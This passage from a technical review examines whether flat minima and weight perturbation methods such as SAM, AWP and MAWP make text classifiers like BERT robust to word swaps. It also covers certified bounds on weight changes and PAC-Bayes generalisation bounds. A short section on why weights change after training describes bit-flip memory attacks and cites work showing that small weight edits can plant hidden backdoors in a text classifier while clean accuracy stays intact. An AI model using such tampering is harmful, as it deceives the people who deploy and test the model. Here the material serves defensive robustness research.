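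The gain also depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 31.7% to 43.6% for the residual network, but only from 39.6% to 42.0% for a WideResNet and from 21.3% to 24.2% for DeiT, an image classifier built from attention layers, like BERT. SAM also did not help with everyday disturbances such as fog, blur and noise. It scored 32.6% on such images, two points below SGD, although two of its variants did slightly better. If SAM had simply made the network rely on sturdier features, one would expect some benefit there too.

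### A word swap as a weight change

For text, the duality between input changes and weight changes is exact at the first step, because word vectors are themselves weights. A classifier looks up "superb" in its table and passes on that row of numbers. If an attacker writes "grand" instead, the classifier passes on the row for "grand". Overwriting the "superb" row with the "grand" row would have the same effect on a review where "superb" occurs only once. The word swap is therefore equivalent to a weight change confined to one row, with a length equal to the distance between the two rows.

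That distance is large compared with the weight changes that MAWP makes in training. For two rows of equal length with cosine similarity $c$, the distance is $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times their length. If $c$ is 0.5, a plausible value for loosely related words, the swap moves the row by its full length. Even for very close synonyms with $c = 0.95$, it moves the row by 32% of its length.

MAWP's weight changes total at most 0.01% of the length of BERT's whole weight vector. The following estimates assume that typical weights are about the same size throughout the network.

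| Change | Movement of one row, as a share of its length |
|---|---|
| Swap between words with $c = 0.5$ | 100% |
| Swap between words with $c = 0.95$ | 32% |
| MAWP, spread over all weights in proportion to their size | 0.01% |
| MAWP, all concentrated in one row | 3.8% |

The last line is an extreme case, since it leaves the rest of the network unchanged, and it is still only an eighth the size of the closest swap. AWP's standard size of 0.5% per layer would allow more. If BERT's table of about 30,000 rows counts as one layer, a perturbation of that size could move a single row by 87% of its length. But a batch contains many words, and the same perturbation spread evenly over 400 different words moves each row by about 4%.

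The perturbation's direction matters as well as its length. It follows the gradient of the loss, which may not point from a word towards any of its synonyms. The perturbation also moves only the vectors of words that occur in the batch, so a synonym that never appears in the training texts keeps its original vector throughout training, unlike in ASCC and DNE.

In higher layers, the comparison is only slightly better for the defence. By Feng and colleagues' formula, an input change in a typical direction corresponds to a relative weight change about $\sqrt{d}$ times smaller, where $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer. With BERT's 768 inputs, a swap that changes a word's internal vector by half its length corresponds to a weight change of about 1.8%, which is several times AWP's standard size and 180 times MAWP's maximum. This estimate leaves out the connections that bypass each layer.

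So weight perturbation cannot work by training the model on word swaps in another form. SAM's results on DistilBERT support this. Its weight change of 0.05 could move one word vector by at most about a tenth of its length if a typical weight is 0.02, yet it reduced the success of both attacks. If flatness is responsible, it must work indirectly. A flatter model may have a gentler slope around each word vector, so that each swap lowers the correct class's score less and the attacker reaches the limit on changed words before the answer flips. This requires the slope near the original word to predict the score at a synonym's vector, which is a full vector length away.

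### Flatness can change while the answers stay the same

A more basic objection is that rescaling between layers can change a network's flatness without changing its behaviour. Laurent Dinh and colleagues made this point in 2017. AWP uses relative limits because of this kind of rescaling.

*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) demonstrates this on an adversarially trained network. Doubling the weights reduced the greatest curvature of the network's loss from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936, while resistance to attack stayed the same. The duality formula explains this result. When a layer's weights are doubled, the same input change corresponds to a weight change twice as long, but the curvature is a quarter as large, so the loss rises by the same amount. Feng and colleagues likewise find that the gap between training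 and test loss depends on sharpness multiplied by the typical length of these equivalent weight changes.

AWP avoids this problem by limiting each layer separately. MAWP uses a single limit, so rescaling one layer against another can still alter which weight perturbations it allows.

Relative limits do not deal with the scale of the final scores. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derive an exact formula for the sharpness of the last layer relative to the size of its weights:

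$$\kappa = \|w\|^2 \,\Big(\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\Big)\,\|\phi\|^2$$

Here $w$ is the last layer's weights, $\phi$ is that layer's input vector, and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to class $j$. The term $p_j(1-p_j)$ is largest when $p_j$ is one half and shrinks to zero as $p_j$ approaches zero or one, so the loss is flatter when the model is more confident.

A classifier rates the film review as positive with a probability of 0.94. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles both scores and raises the probability to 0.996. The factor $\|w\|^2$ grows fourfold, but the confidence term shrinks so much that $\kappa$ still falls by 71%. The classifier still gives every text the same label, so the same word swaps fool it.

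Walter and colleagues tested this rescaling by multiplying the last-layer weights of a trained ResNet-18 by factors from 0.25 to 50 and tracking the loss on CIFAR-10 images during a weak attack. With large factors, the loss hardly rose for most images. Measured by the rise in loss, robustness would appear to improve greatly, although the rescaling changed no predictions. A method that makes a text classifier more confident, as MAWP's normalised descent step may do, can therefore flatten the loss without helping the classifier withstand more word swaps.

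### How far a flat region extends

Flatness does offer some protection close to the input. If a network's loss is at a minimum and an attacker moves the input by at most $\delta$, Walter and colleagues prove that the loss rises by no more than

$$\frac{\delta^2 L^2}{2r^2}\,\kappa \;+\; \frac{\delta^3 L^6}{24\,r^3}\,km$$

In this bound, $L$ is the largest factor by which the layers before the last can magnify an input change, $r$ is a lower limit on the length of $\phi$, $k$ is the number of classes and $m$ is the number of entries in $\phi$. The bound is far too loose to certify a real model, but it shows that flattening the last layer reduces only the first term. The second term remains even at $\kappa = 0$, so a perfectly flat last layer still guarantees safety only within a limited distance. That distance depends heavily on the earlier layers, since doubling $L$ makes the second term 64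 times as large.

The rescaling experiment showed the same limit in practice. As the last-layer weights grew, the loss stayed almost constant over a longer part of the attack and then rose abruptly. The distance at which it rose varied between images and tended to be greater for those where the network was flatter to begin with. These flat regions were still too small to stop an ordinary attack from changing the network's answer.

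Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness along the path of a stronger attack, which took ten steps and could change each colour value by at most 8, the usual limit. Sharpness rose quickly to a peak and then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. The peak lies at the boundary between two classes, where the network is least certain. Beyond it, the attack reaches a wide region where the network is confident again, but wrong. Low sharpness at an input therefore does not mean that the network's answer is correct.

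Word substitution attacks take a different path. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so its altered texts tend to lie just beyond the boundary, near the peak of sharpness rather than in the flat region behind it. It also jumps from one word vector to another without passing through the points in between. A flat region around the original text helps only if it reaches the synonyms' vectors, or if the loss rises slowly beyond its edge. Adversarial training on the word vectors can enlarge the region directly, which may be why Xu and colleagues found weight perturbation more useful when combined with such training.

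### Whether flatter models are more robust

The strongest evidence for a link comes from comparing many trained models. Stutz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 with about twenty variants of adversarial training. For each model, they measured how much the loss on attacked images rose when they changed the weights, once with random changes half the length of each layer's weights and once with worst-case changes 0.075% of that length. They repeated the attack on the images after each change, as in the AWP experiments.

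Models with a flatter loss under random weight changes were clearly more robust. The rise in loss under these changes had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, where 1 is a perfect linear relation. For worst-case changes, which AWP trains against, the correlation was only 0.54. The table below shows some of the results. The errors are the percentage of test images misclassified under AutoAttack, and the last two columns show the rise in loss at the last checkpoint, so lower is better throughout.

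| Method | Error, last checkpoint | Error, early stopping | Random changes | Worst-case changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62.8 | 54.6 | 1.21 | 6.48 |
| With AWP | 54.3 | 53.6 | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| With AutoAugment | 54.0 | 53.5 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| With Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | 56.9 | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| With extra unlabelled images | 48.9 | 48.9 | 0.32 | 1.20 |

AWP made the loss much flatter than plain adversarial training did. But AutoAugment, which only varies the training images, made the loss far flatter than AWP did under worst-case changes and was at most marginally more robust. Entropy-SGD, which like AWP seeks flat regions, gave the flattest loss under random changes, but its error was four points higher than AWP's.

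Early stopping shrinks the difference between AWP and plain adversarial training from 8.5 points to one. A large part of the correlation may therefore reflect how badly each model overfitted, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that making the weight perturbation larger eventually reduces robustness. Overfitting is probably not the whole explanation, because Stutz and colleagues also tested published models that had all stopped early, and these were flatter and more robust than their own models.

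All these measurements concern the loss on attacked images. Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness of the ordinary loss, which SAM produces, cannot be expected to accompany robustness. Their results support AWP more directly than SAM alone. They would be relevant to MAWP only if shifted word vectors resemble the texts that real attackers produce.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested the older claim that flat models do better on ordinary new data. It used measures of sharpness that do not change when layers are rescaled, and repeated the tests with the final scores normalised to remove the effect of overall confidence. Among 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways, flatter models had lower test error only within groups trained with the same image alterations. Across all 200, the relation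 was weak under one version of the measure and reversed under the other. Among image models fine-tuned from CLIP, a network pre-trained on pictures and captions, flatter ones did consistently worse on unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

Sharpness correlated more strongly with the learning rate than with test error. High learning rates led to flatter networks. High rates can also help a network that starts from random weights, but they can damage useful features in a pre-trained one. Flatness and good performance may therefore occur together because the same training settings produce both, and they may not occur together when a developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model.

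The same study includes 50 BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data, and were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences. On HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words instead of meaning, their error on one group of sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness did not distinguish the good models from the bad ones, as its rank correlation with error never exceeded 0.04, where 0 means no relation. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not attack these models with word swaps, but HANS also exposes classifiers that react to words in the wrong way, and flatness did not predict which models would do so.

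## How far weights can change before the answer changes

On a flat loss surface, a small change to the weights raises the average loss only slightly, but it may still change the model's answer to a particular input. Several groups have looked for a stronger guarantee that no weight change up to some size $\epsilon$ can alter the answer to a given input. Tsai and colleagues derive such a guarantee from the margin.

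### Why weights change after training

The most common cause of weight changes is quantisation. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that stores each weight as a whole number of steps. With $Q$ bits per weight, a step is the layer's largest weight divided by $2^{Q-1}-1$, and rounding moves a weight by at most half a step. If the largest weight is 1, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004 with 8 bits and 0.071 with 4.

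Memory faults are rarer but can do more damage. The top bit of an 8-bit weight carries the sign, so flipping it can turn a stored 85 into −43. An attacker can sometimes cause such flips without direct access to the model, because neighbouring rows of memory leak charge into each other. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which one well-chosen flip was enough, on average, to attack a quantised network successfully. Analog chips instead disturb all the weights slightly. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) tests language models under such errors, which stay the same at every step as the model generates text.

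An intruder can also alter a model before others download it. *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (Garg, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that small changes to a trained text classifier's weights can plant hidden behaviour while keeping its accuracy on ordinary texts close to the original. Testing on ordinary texts is therefore not enough to detect the tampering.

### Following the error from one layer

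Tsai and colleagues study feed-forward networks, which pass the input through $L$ layers in turn:

$$f(x) = W_L\,\rho(W_{L-1}\cdots\rho(W_1 x))$$

The activation function $\rho$ must never output a negative value, never decrease as its input rises, and never increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU meets all three conditions. Let $z_k$ be the output of layer $k$, with $z_0 = x$, and suppose that every weight in layer $N$ can change independently by up to $\epsilon$.

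The bound uses two measures of size. For a vector, $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. For a matrix, $R(W)$ is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which Tsai and colleagues write as $\|W^{\top}\|_{1,\infty}$.

1. Each unit in layer $N$ adds up the entries of $z_{N-1}$, multiplied by its weights. If every weight moves by at most $\epsilon$, the total moves by at most $\epsilon\|z_{N-1}\|_1$.
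2. The activation function cannot enlarge this error.
3. Each later hidden layer multiplies the largest error by at most $R(W)$.
4. The last layer computes the scores of classes $i$ and $j$ from its rows $w_i$ and $w_j$. The difference between the scores therefore moves by at most $\|w_i-w_j\|_1$ times the largest error that reaches this layer.

Together, these steps show that the lead of class $i$ over class $j$ can shrink by no more than

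$$\epsilon\,\|z_{N-1}\|_1 \left(\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1} R(W_k)\right)\|w_i-w_j\|_1$$

If the last layer's weights can change, the attacker can lower every weight in the correct class's row by up to $\epsilon$ and raise every weight in a rival's row by the same amount. The entries of $z_{L-1}$ are never negative, so these changes shrink the correct class's lead over that rival by up to $2\epsilon\|z_{L-1}\|_1$. The answer cannot change if the correct class's lead over every other class is larger than the most it can shrink.

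### When every layer changes

With all layers free to move, the errors add up, but each layer now also receives altered inputs. Tsai and colleagues allow for this by replacing $z_k$ with $z_k^*$, which is meant to be the hidden output at its largest. To compute it, they raise every weight by $\epsilon$, except that in the first layer each weight moves in the direction of the sign of the input it multiplies. The total possible loss is then

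$$\sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \epsilon\,\|z_{k-1}^*\|_1 \left(\prod_{m=k+1}^{L-1} R(W_m)\right)\|w_i-w_j\|_1 \;+\; 2\epsilon\,\|z_{L-1}^*\|_1$$

with $z_0^* = x$. If only some layers change, only their terms remain. The version of this formula in the main text of the paper omits a transpose and so uses column sums, but the proof uses row sums, which the argument needs.

Consider a ReLU network with two layers, both of them the identity matrix:

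$$W_1 = W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad x = (2,1)$$

The hidden output and the scores are both $(2,1)$, so the network predicts the first class with a margin of 1. The entries of the input add up to 3, and the two rows of the last layer, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, differ by 2 in total. Changing only the first layer can therefore reduce the margin by up to $3 \times 2 \times \epsilon = 6\epsilon$. Changing only the last layer can also reduce it by up to $2\epsilon \times 3 = 6\epsilon$. In either case, the answer stays the same as long as $\epsilon$ is below $1/6$.

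If both layers change, the largest hidden output is $z_1^* = (2+3\epsilon,\, 1+3\epsilon)$, whose entries add up to $3+6\epsilon$. The bound becomes

$$6\epsilon + 2\epsilon(3+6\epsilon) = 12\epsilon + 12\epsilon^2$$

The bound stays below the margin of 1 until $\epsilon$ reaches about 0.077. If no weight is larger than 1 in magnitude, rounding to 4 bits moves each weight by at most 0.071, so the bound guarantees that the answer stays the same. Rounding to 3 bits can move a weight by up to 0.167, and the guarantee no longer applies.

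The exact limit is easy to find here. The worst first-layer change lowers the first hidden value to $2-3\epsilon$ and raises the second to $1+3\epsilon$. The worst last-layer change then gives a margin of

$$(1-2\epsilon)(2-3\epsilon) - (1+2\epsilon)(1+3\epsilon) = 1-12\epsilon$$

which reaches zero at $1/12$, or about 0.083. The bound is slightly too cautious because it lets the first hidden value fall in one term and rise in the other. No single change to the weights can do both.

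### A gap in the all-layer theorem

For three or more layers, the formula can give too small a value. Raising every weight gives the largest hidden output in the first layer, but not always in later ones, because if a later weight is negative, raising the value it multiplies can lower the output.

In a small network, the scores can shift by more than the formula allows. Suppose the input is $(1,1)$, the first layer is the identity, the second layer has one unit with weights $(1,-1)$, and the last layer gives that unit a weight of 1 for class $i$ and 0 for class $j$. The second layer initially outputs zero, so the scores are equal. If every weight can move by up to 0.1, an attacker can raise the first hidden value to 1.2, lower the second to 0.8, and change the second layer's weights to $(1.1,-0.9)$, making it output 0.6. Changing the last weights to 1.1 and −0.1 then puts class $i$ ahead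 by 0.72, but the formula allows a shift of only 0.688.

The proof assumes that $z_k^*$ is always the largest possible hidden output, which is false here. For ReLU networks, a simple fix is to use the absolute values of the weights, plus $\epsilon$, when computing $z_k^*$ beyond the first layer. This raises the bound in this example to 1.168, which is safe but looser. The single-layer theorem and the two-layer calculation above are unaffected.

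### How depth loosens the guarantee

Every hidden layer between a changed weight and the output multiplies the bound by that layer's largest row sum. The true error grows that fast only if all the incoming errors have the maximum size and their signs match the signs of the weights. This can happen for one unit, but the same errors rarely meet these conditions for every unit in every later layer.

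In a layer with 768 inputs, as in BERT, and random weights of typical size 0.02, the absolute weights in a row add up to about 12, so the bound multiplies the error by 12. Errors with random signs would mostly cancel, and the layer would shrink them to about 0.55 of their size. The bound therefore overstates such errors about 22-fold per layer, or more than ten-trillion-fold over ten layers. A deliberate change can do more harm than a random one, so the true worst case lies between the random-error estimate and the bound.

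Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, developed a tighter method that bounds each unit separately. If weight changes allow the input $y$ of a ReLU unit to lie anywhere between −1 and 3, its output must lie between the lines $0.75y$ and $0.75(y+1)$. If the input is always positive, the unit passes it on unchanged, and if it is always negative, the output is always zero, so in those cases the bounds are exact. Applying the bounds layer by layer gives a lowest possible score for the correct class and a highest possible score for each other class. A search then finds the largest $\epsilon$ at which the correct class's lowest score is still above every other class's highest score.

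When several layers change, the method instead tracks a simple range for each unit. On the worked example with two identity layers, this gives a limit of 0.077, the same as the formula of Tsai and colleagues after correcting a plus sign in the printed lower bound to a minus. They prefer their formula for training because it needs no search.

Even the tighter method weakens quickly as networks get deeper. Weng and colleagues compared their certified limits with the weight changes made by an actual attack on a ten-layer network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The attack alters weights so that the network misclassifies chosen images while most of its other answers stay the same.

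| Layer changed | Certified limit per weight | Largest weight change in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (last) | 0.0083 | 0.073 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 |

At the last layer, the attack's change is about nine times the certified limit. Three layers earlier, it is 21,000 times the limit. The attack also had to preserve other answers, so a smaller change might have flipped a single one. Weng and colleagues take the table as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable, but they also attribute the lower limits at those layers to the looser approximation. The attack's changes shrank by less than half, so most of the drop in the limits probably comes from the approximation.

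Loose certificates can still be useful. Weng and colleagues rounded the weights of an eight-layer SVHN network while limiting how far each weight could move, with the limit based on the certified sizes for 100 training images. This improved test accuracy by around 10% over rounding without limits. They usually set the limit at the median certified size, so it did not guarantee that the answer would stay the same for every image.

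### Bit flips need a different certificate

A single limit on how far every weight can change suits rounding but not bit flips, which change one weight a lot and leave the others unchanged. If a computer stores the weights of the network in the worked example with 4 bits, flipping the sign bit of a weight of 1 turns it into −0.14. Doing this to the top left weight of the first layer lowers the first hidden value to zero, and the network then predicts the second class.

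Zhang and colleagues built a tool, BFAVerifier, for this threat. It replaces a weight with the range of values that bit flips could give it and computes the range of possible outputs. If the result is inconclusive, it uses an exact optimiser. Given enough time, the tool either proves that no flip within the attacker's budget (one weight by default) can succeed or finds every weight where one could. The tests covered networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden units on MNIST and an aircraft collision-avoidance task, and most of these networks proved safe in the settings tested.

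### What a transformer adds

BERT is a transformer, and three of its components fall outside the theorem of Tsai and colleagues.

Attention computes how much each word should draw on every other word by multiplying vectors that all depend on the text and the weights, so no fixed matrix carries the error forward. Layer normalisation divides a vector by its own spread, which can greatly enlarge an error when the spread is small. GELU, the activation function in BERT, breaks all three conditions on $\rho$ because it dips to about −0.17, falls before it rises, and has a slope of up to 1.13. Tsai and colleagues extend their result to convolutional networks, since a convolution is also multiplication by a fixed matrix.

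Later work covers more kinds of network. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a bound for any architecture. If $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights, a change $\Delta\theta$ can alter the answer only if

$$\text{margin} \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L_\theta\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2$$

where $\|\Delta\theta\|_2$ is the ordinary length of the change and $L_\theta$ is the most that the scores can move per unit of weight change. In the worked network, changing only the last layer gives $L_\theta = \sqrt{5}$, the length of $(2,1)$. Any change shorter than 0.316 is then safe, and this is exact: a change of that length can make both scores 1.5.

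$L_\theta$ is hard to find. In a ten-layer network without activation functions, Evans and Tanner could multiply the later matrices together before measuring their effect, so their calculation accounted for errors that cancel. Their bound closely followed the trend of the actual weight changes from layer to layer. For a ResNet-18, they estimated $L_\theta$ from the slope at the trained weights, which was about 564. For one image with a margin of 2.55, this gives a safe length of 0.0032. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, left the answer unchanged even when the total weight change had a length of 0.073, or 23 times the safe length, but the answer flipped at 0.091.

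Evans and Tanner describe the safe range as a provable threshold, given their assumptions. But the slope at one point does not limit the slope elsewhere, so the estimate is not a certificate by itself. They also apply a linear approximation to Phi-2, a transformer language model, and find its later layers more sensitive than its earlier ones. They call that approximation a tool for sensitivity analysis rather than a formal certificate.

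*FragileFlow* (2026) presents the same choice. It explains how to obtain a true bound for transformers by combining limits for each layer, provided the hidden values stay bounded, but describes the result as conservative. For random noise of size $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights, the safe $\sigma$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 1/10,500 for BERT's 110 million weights. The alternative is to use the local slope and either control the remaining curvature separately or ignore it and lose the guarantee.

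The most general tool is auto_LiRPA, which Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduce in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. It automatically chains linear bounds through a network, much as Weng and colleagues do by hand, and it handles transformers. It allows either weights or inputs to vary, but Xu, Shi and colleagues tested weight changes only on a network with three small layers. No one seems to have published a useful certificate against weight changes for a transformer of BERT's size.

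### None of the weight bounds covers a changed word

None of these weight bounds covers a changed word. They all assume that the text stays the same, except BFAVerifier's, which can allow a small range of numerical inputs. In the worked network, the answer to $(2,1)$ stays the same under any weight change up to 0.077, but the input $(1,2)$ gets the opposite answer with the original weights. For the same reason, certifying a classifier on ordinary test texts cannot rule out hidden behaviour on other texts.

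Since a word swap has the same effect as overwriting a row of the word-vector table, a large enough weight certificate for that table could in principle cover the swap. But if typical entries are 0.02 and a swap moves a row by its full length, at least one entry must change by 0.02 or more, and the certificate would have to allow for that. In Weng and colleagues' MNIST network, the certified limit had already fallen to 0.000002 four layers from the end, and BERT's word vectors are much further from the end, below twelve blocks of layers.

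A companion paper by Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, adds the missing input term. If each input number can also move by up to $\epsilon_x$, the worked network can lose a further

$$\epsilon_x\,(2+4\epsilon)(1+2\epsilon)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, weight changes can use up 0.63 of the margin, and the remaining 0.37 allows each input number to move by about 0.15. The term for input changes remains when $\epsilon$ is zero, so even perfect resistance to weight changes would not remove it.

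Their experiments on MNIST fit this separation. A network trained against changed inputs was less robust to weight changes than an ordinary network. One trained against weight changes was only slightly more robust to changed inputs, although its listed training loss also included a penalty on input sensitivity. This second network was trained with penalties based on the bound rather than with attacked images, so the result does not contradict the gains from AWP.

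Existing certificates against word swaps vary the input and keep the weights fixed. Xu, Shi and colleagues used auto_LiRPA to certify a transformer on SST-2 when an attacker may replace up to six words, each with a synonym from a fixed list. An ordinarily trained model had a clean accuracy of 82.0%, and the method guaranteed a correct answer for 38.7% of the test sentences. Training with the method's bounds raised the guaranteed share to 77.4% and lowered clean accuracy to 78.5%. The guaranteed share is a lower limit on accuracy under any attack that keeps to the list and the six-word limit, whereas accuracy measured against one attack may fall under a stronger one.

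## Bounds on generalisation under weight perturbation

A certificate covers only the input it was computed for. A generalisation bound caps the error on new data at the training error plus a penalty. PAC-Bayes bounds, which the SAM and AWP papers cite in support of their methods, use random weight changes as a proof device. Tsai and colleagues use Rademacher complexity to derive a bound that instead treats weight changes as the threat.

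### The PAC-Bayes bound

Instead of judging the trained network alone, a PAC-Bayes bound judges a cloud of networks around it, with weights $w+u$, where $u$ is random noise. Let $Q$ be the distribution of these noisy weights. The bound compares $Q$ with a prior $P$, a distribution over weights that someone must choose before seeing the training data. Foret and colleagues start from this version, which holds with probability at least $1-q$ over the choice of $n$ training examples:

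$$\mathbb{E}_u[L_{\text{new}}(w+u)] \;\le\; L(w) + \Big(\mathbb{E}_u[L(w+u)] - L(w)\Big) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) + \ln(n/q)}{2(n-1)}}$$

$L$ is the error on the training data and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on new data, both between 0 and 1. The first term on the right is the training error. The second is the expected rise in that error under random weight noise, an average form of sharpness. The third depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $Q$ from the prior $P$, which is the average of $\ln(Q/P)$ over weights drawn from $Q$.

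Suppose both distributions are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, $P$ centred on zero and $Q$ on $w$. At the point $w+u$, the logarithm of the ratio is $(\|w+u\|^2-\|u\|^2)/2\sigma^2$, and the terms containing $u$ average out:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For the weights $(3,4)$, which have length 5, the distance term is 12.5 if $\sigma = 1$ and 0.5 if $\sigma = 5$. More noise shrinks this term but usually raises the training error. The formal argument for flatness is that a flat network can take more noise before its error rises, so it can have a lower bound.

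*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) stresses that sharpness controls only one of the two relevant terms and must be combined with a measure such as the norm of the weights. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, add that the norm means little without the margin. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores, so its norm mostly reflects how long it was trained. They therefore divided several norm-based measures by the margin and compared networks trained on true labels with networks that had memorised random ones. As expected, every measure was higher for the networks trained on random labels.

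The same proof works for adversarial training. The error on each example is 1 if any allowed input perturbation makes the network misclassify it, and 0 otherwise. This error is still between 0 and 1, so the bound applies unchanged. The bound would also cover word substitution if $L$ counted the training texts that the network misclassifies under some allowed substitution. Nobody computes that number in training, though. PGD may miss a successful attack, which makes the measured training error too low, and perturbing word vectors gives a different error from substituting words.

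### From average noise to the worst case

SAM and AWP do not minimise an average over random noise. They minimise the loss at the worst nearby weights. To get from one to the other, Foret and colleagues use the fact that Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ on each of $d$ weights has a total length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. They choose $\sigma$ so that the noise almost always stays within SAM's radius $\rho$. Inside that ball the average error cannot exceed the maximum, which gives

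$$L_{\text{new}}(w) \le \max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(w+v) + \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{\|w\|^2}{\rho^2}\big(1+\sqrt{\ln(n)/d}\,\big)^2\Big) + 4\ln(n/q) + \dots}{n-1}}$$

where the dots stand for a smaller term. The left side now refers to the trained network without noise. For that step, Foret and colleagues have to assume that random noise does not lower the error on new data, which is plausible at the end of training but not guaranteed.

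*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* also uses a bound to justify AWP. It sets the noise in proportion to the size of the weights, $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$, which makes the distance term constant and leaves only the expected rise in error to reduce. The expected rise is never larger than the maximum rise, so AWP, which minimises the maximum, also controls the bound.

There is a slip in the constant. Putting $\sigma = \alpha\|w\|$ into the formula for the distance gives $1/(2\alpha^2)$, but the paper prints $1/(2\alpha)$. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $\alpha = 0.005$ and $q = 0.05$, the printed version of the last term is

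$$4\sqrt{\frac{1}{50{,}000}\left(\frac{1}{2\times 0.005} + \ln\frac{2\times 50{,}000}{0.05}\right)} = 4\sqrt{\frac{100+14.5}{50{,}000}} \approx 0.19$$

That would be a useful guarantee, since it allows the error on new images to exceed the noisy training error by at most 19 points. With the correct distance, the 100 becomes 20,000 and the term rises to about 2.5. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound says nothing. (The paper's general inequality also has the logarithm outside the division by $n$, which would make the term at least 15, but the constant printed just after it has the logarithm in the right place.)

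The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. In the version that Foret and colleagues start from, the same $\alpha$ gives 0.45, which looks informative again. But $\alpha$ is the size of the noise on each weight relative to the length of the whole weight vector, so it is not comparable with AWP's relative perturbation size. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so noise with $\alpha = 0.005$ is $0.005\sqrt{11{,}000{,}000} \approx 17$ times as long as the weight vector, which would destroy everything the network has learned. The table gives the last term for smaller amounts of noise.

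| $\alpha$ | Length of the noise, relative to the weights | Last term, AWP's form (corrected) | Last term, standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 17 | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.0003 | 1 | 42 | 7.4 |
| 0.0000015 | 0.005 | 8,400 | 1,500 |

The last row matches the weight changes that AWP makes in training. Even in the standard form, the term falls below 1 only when the noise is more than seven times as long as the weights. Foret and colleagues' final bound is tighter because the prior has its own variance, so the distance grows only logarithmically. For the same network, with $\rho$ at 0.5% of the weights' length, the last term of this bound is still about 48. It would fall below 1 only for a network with fewer than about 4,700 weights.

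AWP's argument also has a problem with the prior, which must not depend on the training data. Its variance is $\alpha^2\|w\|^2$, and $w$ is the result of training. Foret and colleagues avoid this by fixing a list of possible variances in advance and proving the bound for all of them at once. They give the bound for the $j$-th variance a failure probability of $6q/(\pi^2 j^2)$, so that the probabilities add up to $q$. They can then pick the best variance after training, and this adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound. The same method would work for AWP.

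Correcting the constants would not fix the bound's reliance on the *average* rise in error. Training with random noise would reduce that average directly, whereas AWP reduces it only by reducing the much larger worst-case rise. If the bound explained AWP's success, random noise should have worked at least as well, but in Wu and colleagues' experiments it hardly helped at any size. The bound does fit one result from Stutz and colleagues, who found that flatness under random weight changes tracked robustness more closely than flatness under worst-case changes.

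### A better prior for fine-tuned models

A prior centred on zero is a poor choice for a text classifier built on BERT. The last term of Foret and colleagues' bound is about 170 with 110 million weights, the 67,000 sentences of SST-2 and MAWP's largest relative weight change of 0.0001. The pre-trained weights do not depend on the labelled sentences used for fine-tuning, so the prior can be centred on them instead. The distance is then $\|w-w_{\text{pre}}\|^2/2\sigma^2$, which measures only how far fine-tuning has moved the weights.

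In the standard form, the last term drops below 1 when the noise is at least 20 times as long as the distance fine-tuning moved the weights. If fine-tuning moved the weights by 1% of their length, the classifier would have to keep working under random changes of 20% of their length. This is far more realistic than noise several times as long as the weights. The MAWP experiments did not test it, so it remains open whether a PAC-Bayes bound could be informative for such a model.

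### Sharpness and norm as predictors

A bound too loose to guarantee anything may still rank models correctly, but the evidence is mixed. In 2019, Yiding Jiang and colleagues compared more than 40 measures across over 10,000 trained models. Two of the measures combined sharpness with a norm in a fixed formula, and their rank agreement with the actual generalisation gap was only 0.360 and 0.398, where 1 is perfect. Leaving out the norm made little difference.

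In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that sharpness and complexity could together explain the generalisation gap, but that the formula combining them was at fault. They kept the two quantities separate, compared only pairs of models in which one was both flatter and less complex than the other, and counted how often that model still had the larger gap. With suitable measures, the two quantities together explained the gap well across many architectures, datasets and training methods, though some settings remained unexplained.

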